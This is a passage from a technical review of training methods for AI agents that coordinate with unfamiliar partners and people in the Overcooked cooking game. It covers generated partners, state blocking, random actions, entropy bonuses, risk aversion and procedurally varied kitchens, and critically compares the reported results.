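CoMeDi's final agent also had gaps in its experience, because it did not train as a best response to the population. It learned through self-play while imitating recordings of each of the eight training partners playing with a copy of itself. In Cramped Room, some agents picked up an onion and waited for the person to fetch a plate. If the person did not, the agent kept waiting instead of putting the onion down and fetching the plate itself. Sarkar and colleagues explain that none of the self-play games had included this kind of correction.

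### Partners from a generative model

A fixed population contains only as many partners as the researchers train. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a population to train a model that can produce unlimited new partners. The method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that represent a player's style, and the decoder predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. For each training game, GAMMA draws new numbers at random, and the decoder plays as that partner. Numbers between those of two recorded players can produce a style between theirs.

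Liang and colleagues tested the agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a variation of it where players can make onion or tomato soup. The table shows the average team scores in one-minute games. Each pair of columns compares agents trained with the original partners to agents trained with GAMMA partners modelled on the same source.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, original | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, original | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
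|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recorded human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

GAMMA helped in seven of the eight comparisons, although the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. The highest scores, 91.1 and 93.1, came from a model trained on MEP partners and then adjusted towards human play. But in Multi-strategy Counter, its score was not significantly better than the 85.3 achieved by training with an ordinary clone of human players.

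FCP did much worse here than in the 2021 study, where it beat training with a human clone. Liang and colleagues used eight seeds instead of 32 and trained the final agent for 100 million steps instead of a billion, so the table does not show how well FCP can perform. FCP, MEP and CoMeDi are still standard baselines, and Zhang and colleagues use them in a study that varies the kitchens as well as the partners.

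GAMMA cannot produce a strategy that is entirely missing from the partners it learns from. In Multi-strategy Counter, none of the CoMeDi partners used tomatoes, and the GAMMA model trained on them never made tomato soup either. Liang and colleagues explain that CoMeDi avoids populations containing both onion-soup and tomato-soup players, because the two can ruin a shared pot beyond recovery. Mixed play probably contributes to this, since it penalises a new partner when the game switches to self-play after the pot is ruined.

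People described some of the baseline agents as erratic, for example moving onions around for no apparent reason. Liang and colleagues suspect that human behaviour had put the agents in situations they had not met in training. They support this with a plot in which GAMMA's partners cover a larger area than the original populations. But each point represents a whole game, as encoded by GAMMA's own network, so the plot does not show how many kitchen states the agents had met. The improvement with people is better evidence that the extra partners were useful, but it does not show that new states were the reason.

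### Partners written by language models

In PopGen, a method that Teiletche and colleagues introduced in October 2026, a large language model writes many descriptions of how somebody might play, such as a chef who specialises in taking onions to the pot, and selects the best. It then writes a program for each. Another model checks whether the program's play matches the description, and an adviser model suggests corrections. The final agent trains with these programs as its partners.

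The researchers tested the agents in a single large kitchen with four scripted partners, each of which did only part of the work:

- "Fill only" put onions in the pot but did not start the cooking, which takes a separate action in this version.
- "Fill & Start" also started the cooking but never served.
- "Fetch & Serve" fetched dishes and delivered soup.
- "Wait & Serve" waited at the pot until the soup was ready and then served it.

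A good partner has to do the jobs that the other player leaves undone. The table shows how many times per game the trained agents did three of the jobs, averaged over the four scripted partners. It also shows each agent's reward with the partner it did worst with, averaged over five training runs. The rewards include points for individual jobs, so they are not comparable with scores in other studies.

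| Agent's training partners | Onions put in pot | Pots started | Soups served | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 31.2 |
| Self-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| FCP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| MEP | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 6.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 11.2 |

With "Fill only", the agents trained with self-play partners fetched a dish about 22 times per game but never collected any soup, because nobody started the pot. The PopGen agents changed tasks depending on their partner. They put about five onions in the pot with each of the serving partners but almost none with the partners that filled the pot themselves, and they served about eight soups with "Fill & Start".

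The FCP agents' failure is surprising, since Strouse and colleagues' agents coped well with untrained partners. The choice of checkpoints may explain the difference. Strouse and colleagues included untrained networks among the training partners, which forced the agent to do nearly everything itself. Teiletche and colleagues took checkpoints from the early, middle and late stages of only four runs, and even the early checkpoints may already have been handling the onions.

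PopGen's advantage is also less certain than its average suggests. Its worst-case reward of 31.2 has a standard deviation of 44.6 across the five runs, so some runs must have done much worse. CoMeDi's agents did better with the two serving partners, earning 141 and 112, while PopGen's agents earned 53 with each. The test also favors PopGen because the scripted partners differ in which jobs they do, much like the partners in PopGen's written descriptions. People rarely avoid onions for a whole game, and the study had no human players.

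### Different trajectories and different strategies

Teiletche and colleagues object that most earlier methods measure variety in trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in a game. Two chefs can follow very different trajectories even if both only carry onions. A population selected for different trajectories may therefore move in varied ways but still lack strategies that require a different response from a partner.

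The same objection applies to state diversity as a target. The state includes the chefs' positions, so two partners who carry onions along different routes produce different states at almost every step, even though the agent's best plan with either is to serve the soup. Two other partners may be in the same state, empty-handed beside an empty pot, and then act differently, with one fetching onions and the other a dish. The first pair would count as more varied by number of states, although the second pair requires the agent to learn two different jobs.

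Differences in route sometimes matter, though. An agent with a precise routine needs practice with small differences in timing, and training with several partners that carry onions would provide some. Brittleness also complicates Sarkar and colleagues' test, since chefs with the same strategy may fail after swapping places only because they can't handle each other's routes.

Teiletche and colleagues measure strategic variety by how much the partners' written descriptions differ. They trained agents with one to eight distinct partners, keeping the amount of training fixed. Every agent trained with one or two partners failed almost completely with at least one scripted partner. The worst-case reward rose sharply with three training partners, and the descriptions stopped becoming more varied after four. A few well-chosen partners can therefore prevent failures that still occurred after training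 with 12 FCP partners.

But partners don't always play as described. In Overcooked, the programs matched their descriptions in about 63 percent of checks on new starting positions. The researchers also used the same descriptions to train neural-network partners with rewards written by a language model. These partners matched in only 41 percent of checks, and agents trained with them scored lower with the scripted partners. The intended strategies were the same, so the difference came from how well the partners carried them out. This may also explain part of PopGen's advantage over self-play populations, since the self-play partners in this study hardly ever served a soup.

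## Blocking states, adding random actions and rewarding randomness

An agent can also encounter unusual behaviour in training without a stored population of partners. Its partner can be a second network that keeps changing its route, or a copy of the agent that makes random moves. Training can reward the agent for being less predictable, or add an adversary that looks for the agent's weaknesses. All of these methods make games unfold differently from usual while the agent is still learning.

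### Partners that avoid part of the game

State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), a method Kang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, penalizes the training partner in some situations without changing the kitchen itself. For example, if the partner loses points whenever it uses the top corridor of Counter Circuit, it has to find another way to cook, and the agent has to cook with a partner that takes a different route.

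SBC trains two networks side by side. One becomes the final agent and the other is its "blocking-aware" partner. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws one or more states from a store of past play. These are the blocked states for the round.
2. The partner network plays with a copy of itself and loses points for being near a blocked state. Its input includes the blocked states, so one network can learn many different detours.
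3. The final agent plays the ordinary game without a penalty. Its partner is either a copy of itself or the blocking-aware network, with equal probability. The agent gets no information about which states are blocked.
4. The algorithm updates its estimate of how much each blocked state harms the partner, which affects how often it will draw that state again.

The partner's reward at each step is

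$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s\in\tilde S}\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+c},$$

where *r*<sub>t</sub> is the ordinary reward, *S̃* is the set of blocked states, α sets the size of the penalty and *c* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose there is one blocked state and α is 0.1. A partner that stays at a distance of 1 loses about 0.1 points per step, or 40 points in a 400-step game. At a distance of 10 it loses about 4. A detour that costs one soup, worth 20 points, therefore pays off, while a detour that costs two does not.

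In Overcooked, Kang and colleagues measure the distance between two states by comparing the network's internal encodings of them, not by counting squares. Two states are close if the network encodes them similarly, so blocking the same state may rule out different states in different training runs.

Some states are essential. A partner that avoids every state in which a chef picks up a plate can't serve soup, and the agent would learn little from it. SBC estimates how essential a state is by its value gap,

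$$\Delta V(\tilde s)=V(s_0)-\tilde V(s_0,\tilde s),$$

which is the score the ordinary agent expects at the start of a game minus the score the partner expects with *s̃* blocked. The probability of drawing a state is proportional to exp(−βΔ*V*). The setting β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so at first the algorithm draws all stored states equally often. By the end, if one state's value gap is 2 points larger than another's, the algorithm draws it about *e*<sup>2</sup>, or 7.4, times less often.

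SBC also takes two features from an earlier method called E3T. Partners sometimes act at random, and the agent receives a prediction of its partner's next action.

### Results in the five layouts

Kang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method in the standard layouts. SBC used 30 million training steps, shared between its two networks. Most of the other methods also used 30 million, but GAMMA used 100 million and Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which trains one agent in many different kitchens, used 3 billion. Each cell gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score.

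| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 | 500 / 499 |
| FCP | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 | 498 / 479 |
| MEP | 87 / 83 | 142 / 143 | 203 / 205 | 38 / 43 | 40 / 64 |
| GAMMA | 66 / 74 | 143 / 142 | 181 / 182 | 108 / 129 | 240 / 240 |
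| E3T | 121 / 38 | 181 / 98 | 234 / 165 | 176 / 105 | 229 / 226 |
| CEC | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 221 / 219 | 112 / 81 | 283 / 251 |
| SBC | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 | 500 / 493 |

SBC had the best cross-play score in four layouts. In Coordination Ring, it beat the second-best method, CEC, by 141 points. FCP was second in the other three, behind SBC by 61 points in Counter Circuit, 29 in Cramped Room and 20 in Forced Coordination. In Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play scored slightly higher than SBC, by less than the spread between runs, although Kang and colleagues write that SBC came first in every layout.

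The method did little harm to self-play scores, which fell by 7 points in Forced Coordination and rose by 88 in Counter Circuit and 46 in Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, SBC's agents did much better with unfamiliar partners than FCP's did, but SBC still had a 78-point gap between self-play and play with unfamiliar partners, compared with 4 for FCP. FCP's gap was small because its agents also scored poorly in self-play.

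The comparison probably favours SBC. Kang and colleagues chose α and the maximum number of blocked states separately for each layout, but list the same settings for the other methods in all five. Their FCP population included checkpoints from 10, 20 and 30 million steps, but not the untrained partners used in the original method. Their MEP agents scored only 40 with copies of themselves in Asymmetric Advantages, where ordinary self-play scored 500, so they had barely learned to cook there.

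Training an SBC agent took about two and a half hours on average, compared with an hour and a half for ordinary self-play, just over three hours for FCP and six and a half for GAMMA.

### Removing parts of the method

Kang and colleagues also trained versions of SBC with one part changed or removed. The table shows their cross-play scores.

| Version | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages |
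|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SBC | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 | 493 |
| No action prediction | 142 | 193 | 244 | 103 | 448 |
| All stored states equally likely | 119 | 257 | 247 | 115 | 459 |
| Penalty only for exact visits | 123 | 208 | 242 | 74 | 468 |
| No copies of itself as partners | 69 | 40 | 70 | 76 | 469 |
| No blocking-aware partners | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 | 226 |

The average over the five layouts fell from 279 to 126 without the blocking-aware partners and to 145 without the copies. Kang and colleagues conclude that the blocking-aware partners matter most, but this ranking depends on one layout, Asymmetric Advantages. In the other four, the average was 102 without the blocking-aware partners and 64 without the copies. An agent that trains only with partners on detours may never learn to work with one that takes the direct route. Its varied experience would then help little in cross-play,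 because the other agents in the test are not avoiding anything.

The version without blocking-aware partners is essentially E3T, and its average is identical to E3T's in all five layouts. Separate experiments would be unlikely to match like this, so the two rows may come from the same runs, although the reported spreads differ. Either way, the scores suggest that the share of SBC's improvement due to E3T's random actions and predictions varies by layout. In Forced Coordination, E3T scored 95 points more than ordinary self-play, and SBC scored 55 more than E3T. In Counter Circuit, E3T gained 6 points over self-play, and SBC added another 130.

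The version that penalizes exact visits scored 123 in Counter Circuit, compared with 38 without blocking-aware partners. This is puzzling because a partner can usually avoid one exact state by waiting a step, so the penalty should hardly change its route. Some of the benefit may come from training with a second network that has its own habits. But cross-play scores were lowest with α set to zero in all four layouts where Kang and colleagues varied it. If the second network was still a partner in those runs, the penalty itself must have helped.

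### Games with people

Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with an agent from each of the seven methods in each of the five layouts, without knowing which method had produced the agent. SBC scored highest in every layout, both with people and with models of human players. Its agents also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people rated them highest for coordination.

The methods below first place ranked in a different order with people than in cross-play. The table shows the average number of deliveries in games with people for the six methods with published counts.

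| Method | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|
| SBC | 2.9 |
| E3T | 2.6 |
| MEP | 2.1 |
| FCP | 1.4 |
| GAMMA | 1.4 |
| Ordinary self-play | 1.2 |

FCP had higher cross-play scores than E3T in every layout, but teams of people and E3T agents delivered almost twice as much soup as teams of people and FCP agents. Cross-play was therefore a poor guide to which of these methods would work better with humans. However, the delivery counts are averages over five layouts, so a large difference in one layout could hide small differences in the others. Passed objects were received an average of only 0.7 times per game with E3T agents, compared with 2.2 times with SBC agents, so E3T agents may have worked more independently.

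### Conventions or unfamiliar states

Kang and colleagues attribute cross-play failures to incompatible conventions, while Gessler and colleagues attribute most of them to inexperience with the states that unfamiliar partners produce. SBC's success fits both explanations, because a partner that avoids the top corridor follows a different convention and also reaches the pots at different times, leaves objects in different places and meets the agent in different squares.

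To support their explanation, Kang and colleagues plotted the paths of the blocking-aware partners and showed that these paths cover the range of paths taken by self-play agents from different runs. But a path is a series of states, so the plots are equally good evidence of broader state coverage.

Their other test game, in which four agents have to reach four different goals, seems better suited to isolating conventions. SBC agents scored 982 with their own copies and 957 with unfamiliar partners, while FCP, the next-best method, scored 236 with unfamiliar partners. But training with blocking-aware partners also gives the agents practice in states where two of them head for the same goal. They may have learned to handle these states, to recognise other agents' choices, or both.

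Kang and colleagues did not include state-augmented self-play, which would have been the most informative comparison because it adds states but no new partners. Augmented agents in the earlier study scored 198 in Coordination Ring and 193 in Forced Coordination, and SBC scored 316 and 160, but the two studies' ordinary agents differed too much for a direct comparison.

With the same code, researchers could answer the question more directly by saving states from games with blocking-aware partners and training another agent in self-play from those states. If this agent did as well as SBC, the new states would be enough to explain the improvement. If it did much worse, the agent must also need practice with a partner that sticks to a different plan.

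### A partner that sometimes acts at random

E3T, short for Efficient End-to-End Training, uses simpler disturbances. Yan, Guo and colleagues introduced it in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) as a cheaper alternative to populations. They argue that a good training partner has to be both skilled and varied. In E3T, a copy of the agent supplies the skill and random actions supply the variety:

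$$\pi_{\text{partner}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{agent}}+\varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}}.$$

Kang and colleagues set ε to 0.3 in their E3T runs, which means the partner picks a random action in 30 percent of steps. On average, one in six of those random actions is the one the copy would have chosen anyway, so the partner departs from a fixed routine in about a quarter of steps, or about 100 times in a 400-step game.

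These departures take the agent into many states near its usual routine, but they rarely make it follow a different plan. Suppose the copy always travels clockwise round Coordination Ring. The chance that random actions take it five squares the other way without interruption is (0.3/6)<sup>5</sup>, or about one in three million, because five particular actions have to come up in a row. A partner that avoids the clockwise route can go the other way for the whole game. This may be why blocking states added so much more than random actions in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

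E3T also helps the agent adapt to its partner. A separate network predicts the partner's next action from its recent states and actions, and the agent uses this prediction when choosing its own action. An improvement from E3T could therefore come from better recognition of a partner's habits as well as from new states.

Yan and colleagues report that, on average across the five layouts, E3T did as well as or better than the population methods with other artificial partners. In Kang and colleagues' runs, where E3T agents played with E3T agents from other runs, FCP did better than E3T in every layout. E3T improved on ordinary self-play by 95 points in Forced Coordination and 57 in Coordination Ring, but did worse in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages.

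It also lowered the self-play score in every layout, by 19 points in Cramped Room, 106 in Coordination Ring and 271 in Asymmetric Advantages. A fast routine with precise timing is less useful with a partner that often makes a wrong move, so the agents may have settled on slower routines. But SBC also includes random actions and still scored 500 in Asymmetric Advantages, so random actions do not always cause such a loss.

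Yan and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by training for the mixed partner instead of the copy. If *R* is the largest possible reward in one step, the loss is at most

$$\frac{4\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is the discount factor, so later rewards count for less. With ε = 0.3, *R* = 20 and γ = 0.99, the formula allows a loss of up to 240,000 points, but no pair could earn more than 20/(1 − 0.99) = 2,000 discounted points. For these values of *R* and γ, the guarantee rules out no possible loss unless ε is below 0.0025.

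E3T trains quickly, though. In Kang and colleagues' runs, it took only seven minutes longer than ordinary self-play on average. Yan and colleagues report that MEP can take over 15 hours for one layout on a single graphics card, while self-play takes less than one hour.

### A larger bonus for randomness

E3T makes the partner more random, whereas an entropy bonus makes the agent itself more random and, in self-play, its partner too. Forkel and colleagues tried much larger bonuses than PPO normally uses, then removed the randomness after training by having the agents always take their most probable action.

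A one-move game shows why this can help. Two players each choose A, B or C, and both receive the points shown in the table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary self-play settles on A or B and earns 2 points. If half of the runs choose A and half choose B, unfamiliar partners average zero points. C earns 1 point whatever the partner chooses. A large entropy bonus keeps the partner from settling on A or B during training. With a partner that chooses all three actions equally often, A earns a third of a point on average and C earns 1, so the agent learns to prefer C. Forkel and colleagues found that agents learned this preference once the bonus's coefficient passed a threshold somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

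They also proved that every game of this general kind has a threshold above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point. The proof assumes exact updates and a separate set of action probabilities for every possible history, so it does not cover neural networks trained on a sample of games.

In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues trained agents for 100 million steps with coefficients of up to 0.50 on the reward for randomness, whereas the earlier studies they cite used at most 0.1. As the coefficient rose, cross-play scores approached self-play scores. After training, agents scored much higher when they took their most probable action than when they kept acting randomly. When they took the most probable action, their cross-play scores, and sometimes their self-play scores, could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50. The loss in self-play was therefore often temporary.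 The paper shows its Overcooked results as curves, without a table of scores.

Agents without memory that always take their most probable action can get stuck repeating a useless move. Forkel and colleagues' agents had no memory, but their input included the current time step, which may have helped them avoid this.

The results don't show whether the agents improved because they visited more states. Chefs that act more randomly spread their training over more of the kitchen, and the bonus keeps this variety from disappearing as they get better. But the game with A, B and C has only one state, and a large bonus solves it by discouraging an arbitrary convention. Both effects could contribute to the improvement in Overcooked.

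High entropy can also prevent useful coordination. In a version of the Cat-Dog game where Alice gives up 3 points to show Bob the pet, the method found the safe solution. When she had to give up 8 points, showing the pet was still the best safe choice, but Alice learned to end the game instead because Bob guessed too randomly during training for her to risk losing so many points. In the card game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the entropy bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play.

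The other methods lack an important comparison with self-play that uses a larger bonus for randomness. Kang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 for everything they trained in Overcooked, so their results do not show how much state blocking would add to self-play with a coefficient of 0.50.

### Preparing for a partner that performs worse

Random actions are often harmless, whereas a risk-averse agent prepares for the changes in its partner's behavior that would hurt it most. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) train each agent with an adversary that replaces its partner and tries to lower the agent's score. The adversary has to stay close to the real partner's policy, because an adversary that could do anything might teach the agent to expect only sabotage.

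If μ is the partner's policy and *p* is the adversary's, the agent π tries to maximise

$$\min_p\left[U(\pi,p)+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\mu)\right],$$

where *U* is the agent's expected score. The KL divergence measures how far the adversary's action probabilities are from the partner's, and a larger τ lets the adversary depart further from them.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points if its partner does a job and nothing otherwise, and the partner does the job 90 percent of the time. The expected score is 9. The risk-averse value is about 8.4 with τ = 0.1 but only 2.3 with τ = 1. An agent with τ = 1 therefore has good reason to learn to do the job itself, even though its partner usually does it.

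Qu and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked without soup deliveries. The team earns 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each agent loses 0.2 points for moving and 2 for a collision. These individual penalties, which the original game does not have, give each agent a reason to leave the work to its partner. In all 30 ordinary training runs, one agent hardly moved while the other did the work.

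Such a pair can score well together, but a new pair may contain two agents that each wait for the other to work. The workers also have little experience with an active partner. Risk-averse training removed this pattern once τ was large enough. Both agents worked, their training scores rose, and they scored almost as well with unfamiliar partners. Qu and colleagues report that their method did much better than FCP in this game. They argue that an entropy bonus alone does not reliably stop agents from leaving the work to others.

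The adversary exposes the agent to more states in which a job remains undone or the partner is in the way, because those states lower the score. Practice in such states could also help an agent in ordinary Overcooked that has never handled onions because its partner always did. But the private costs caused the problem in this experiment, so the improvement there may differ in size. Risk aversion did not reduce the training score in this experiment, but slightly reduced it in another game, where two agents chase a third.

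Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, tested risk aversion in a version of Overcooked with soup deliveries, using a different learning algorithm. Agents with different degrees of risk aversion earned similar scores in self-play. They then made the partner take the same action, such as moving in one direction, in a random 30 percent of steps. Moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their original score, while agents with less or no risk aversion kept less than 40 percent.

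They also paired risk-averse agents with partners trained by another method. At moderate levels of risk aversion, the agents earned two to three times as much reward as their partners. Both chefs receive the reward for a delivery, so the difference presumably came from the extra rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot. The risk-averse agents may have done more of the preparation without the pair delivering more soup, so the difference isn't strong evidence of good teamwork.

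## Training in many different kitchens

Changing the partner or the starting state leaves the walls, pots and dispensers where they were. If the kitchen changes before every game, an agent can't rely on a memorised routine, even if its partner is always a copy of itself. "Three squares left, then interact" may fetch an onion every time in one kitchen and lead into a wall in the next. To score in both, the agent has to locate the onions and find a route to them.

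Suppose *P*(*m*) is the probability of playing in kitchen *m*, and *d*<sub>π,π</sub>(*s* | *m*) is the share of the game that an agent and its copy spend in state *s* there. A state now includes the positions of the walls and equipment. The agent's state distribution in training is

$$d^{\mathrm{env}}_{\pi}(s)=\sum_m P(m)\,d_{\pi,\pi}(s\mid m).$$

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) defines a kitchen by its starting states, because the rules of the game are the same everywhere. Training in many kitchens therefore uses a distribution over starting states, as Knott and colleagues' diverse starts do. The difference is that chefs can clear a counter but can't move a wall, so an agent in a new kitchen stays in new states for the whole game.

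New kitchens also rule out some conventions. Two copies can't settle on always using the top pot if the pots are somewhere else in the next game, but they can still settle on travelling clockwise, which works in any kitchen with a loop.

In an early experiment on the number of training kitchens, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) trained self-play agents in 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated kitchens and then paired agents from different training groups. In 100 kitchens that were new to all the agents, scores rose steadily with the number of kitchens either partner had trained in. In a kitchen that all the agents had trained in, the best pairs had trained in 100 or 1,000 kitchens, and those that had trained in 10,000 did worse. Training in many kitchens can therefore reduce an agent's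 skill in a particular one.

### A game with two destinations

Jha and colleagues first tried their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), in a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares, each equally far from both agents. The agents lose 1 point every step and earn 3 points for each step they spend on different green squares. An ideal pair takes three steps to reach the squares and stays there for the other 97, which gives 97 × 2 − 3 = 191 out of 200 points, or 0.955.

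Agents trained by ordinary self-play in this arrangement failed with partners from other training runs, because some pairs had learned to go one way and some the other. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) did better, but failed when the researchers moved the squares or the starting positions. The CEC agents trained in self-play with random positions that never included the original arrangement. They scored 0.931 in that arrangement with unfamiliar partners, equivalent to losing fewer than two steps per game compared with the ideal pair.

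Nothing in the original arrangement favours either square, so the CEC agents must have reacted to each other's first moves or learned the same way of breaking ties. When the researchers added a second pair of squares in another colour, which doubled the number of good plans from two to four, the agents' score with unfamiliar partners fell to 0.404. Population training scored 0.251 and ordinary self-play 0.083. Varied positions helped in both versions, but left more disagreement when there were more good plans to choose from.

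### The kitchen generator

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that builds each kitchen in five steps:

1. It picks one of the five standard layouts at random and keeps only the walls and floor.
2. It puts an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser, a pot and a serving area in random places that a chef can reach.
3. It adds a second one of each wherever there is room.
4. It places the chefs at random, but on opposite sides in layouts with a dividing wall, so that between them they can reach everything.
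5. It turns half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and fills the space around each kitchen with walls to make a nine-by-nine grid.

The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens, all of them solvable. It rejects any kitchen with the same equipment arrangement as a test layout, so the agents never train in the five standard kitchens.

Each agent trained for 3 billion steps. If a game lasts 400 steps, that is 7.5 million games, so an agent would almost never see the same kitchen twice. The agents' networks had memory, and versions without it failed to learn. The agents' scores were still rising when training ended.

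### Results with unfamiliar agents and with people

The researchers compared CEC with self-play, FCP and E3T, the method in which the partner sometimes acts at random. They trained the self-play, FCP and E3T agents separately in each standard layout, also for 3 billion steps. With unfamiliar partners, CEC agents had the highest average score over the five layouts, although they had not trained in the test kitchens and the other agents had. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the FCP and E3T agents scored zero.

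Jha and colleagues also gave copies of the CEC agents another 100 million steps of self-play in a single standard layout. This considerably raised their scores with unfamiliar partners in that layout but lowered them in the 100 generated kitchens. Self-play in one kitchen usually makes agents from different runs incompatible, but these agents may have kept their flexible habits and only learned where things were.

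The size of CEC's advantage depends on the baselines and how they are trained. In Kang and colleagues' rerun, FCP beat CEC with unfamiliar partners in four of the five layouts. Jha and colleagues trained their self-play agents with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, half of Kang and colleagues' value. Forkel and colleagues' results suggest that such a low value widens the gap between self-play and cross-play.

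Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. Teams with CEC agents scored higher than teams with FCP agents (p < .001) but lower than teams with E3T agents. But people rated the CEC agents the most adaptable and least frustrating, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of the way is a general norm that is useful in almost any kitchen, and that adapting to a person can lower the score if the person plays badly.

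They explain the results with unfamiliar agents in the same way. In their view, an agent trained in one kitchen learns a sequence of moves, while one trained in many learns the structure of the task, such as cooking onions and then delivering the soup. *InfiniteKitchen*, a 2024 workshop paper that preceded the study, attributed the effect to "maximally general norms".

Maps of the squares that trained agents visited in Counter Circuit fit this explanation. One self-play agent circled the kitchen clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they struggled when paired. A CEC agent could work with either of them. It spread its time more evenly over the kitchen, but still spent most of it near the pots, dispensers and serving area. As Jha and colleagues point out, an agent that moved at random would also cover the kitchen evenly. The maps also don't show what the chefs were holding, what lay on the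 counters, or which situations the agents could handle.

### Kitchens designed automatically

The CEC agents had never seen the test kitchens, but they had trained in kitchens with the same walls. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* sets a harder test, in which the training program uses no information about the standard layouts. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues trained agents for about 400 million steps in kitchens with up to 15 freely placed walls, and compared four ways of choosing the kitchens.

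They tested each agent with a copy of itself in the five standard layouts and in 32 others, made largely by mirroring, turning and squeezing simple kitchens. The table shows the average scores for their best type of network.

| How the program chose training kitchens | Five standard layouts | 32 other layouts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| By replaying those with the most left to learn (PLR) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
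| By making small changes to earlier ones (ACCEL) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| With a second network that learned to design them (PAIRED) | 13.1 | 19.9 |

An agent trained directly in the five standard layouts averaged 216.8 there. Even the best of the other agents averaged less than one soup per game and delivered at least two in only 14.6 percent of games. Most of that success came in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages.

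Ruhdorfer and colleagues blame the training kitchens more than the agents' networks. About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible to cook in, and many others required long detours. The automatic designers tended to produce open, simple kitchens where the chefs did not have to coordinate closely. The agents did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between the equipment. Their scores also varied widely between layouts that called for the same strategy, which suggests that they had learned particular spatial patterns.

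The PAIRED agents were also weak with unfamiliar partners, often doing only slightly better than a random agent. This is little evidence about conventions, since they could hardly cook in these kitchens even with copies of themselves.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that CEC trains on variations of the test layouts. In what they describe as a preliminary analysis, they retrained CEC agents and tested them in the 32 other layouts. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 games. Testing on Jha and colleagues' 100 new kitchens does not address the objection, because the generator built them from the same five sets of walls. Jha and colleagues criticise the challenge for including impossible kitchens. Both objections have merit. Solvable kitchens are more useful for training, but CEC agents seem to have learned rules that apply to rearrangements of five floor plans, not to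 kitchens in general.

Automatic selection worked better when every kitchen was solvable. You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, generated 6,000 small kitchens and used a path-finding program to check that the chefs could reach the equipment. The agent trained with frozen earlier versions of itself, and training favoured combinations of kitchen and partner that produced low scores. When paired with a model of human play in five new kitchens, these agents did better than agents trained in randomly chosen kitchens and agents whose training kitchens were chosen by regret, an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. In games with 20 people, they came first in every kitchen except the hardest. You, Ha and colleagues warn that a low score may also mean that a combination is too hard to learn from, and that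 an agent's earlier versions do not differ much in strategy.

### Varying the partners as well

Jha and colleagues tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners by adding E3T's random actions to CEC. The average cross-play score in the standard layouts fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that so much variation requires a larger network and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues later got better results with Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which replaces the random actions with a fixed population of partners. They first train six agents by self-play in kitchens from the CEC generator and keep early, middle and late checkpoints of each, as in FCP. They then freeze these partners and train the final agent with them, again in a new kitchen each game.

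The final agent also has to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own next action. Its training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\mu}\big[J(\pi,\mu;m)\big]-\lambda L_{\text{pred}},$$

where *J*(π, μ; *m*) is the expected score with partner μ in kitchen *m*, *L*<sub>pred</sub> is the prediction error and λ is its weight. To predict the next state well, the network has to learn what different partners tend to do.

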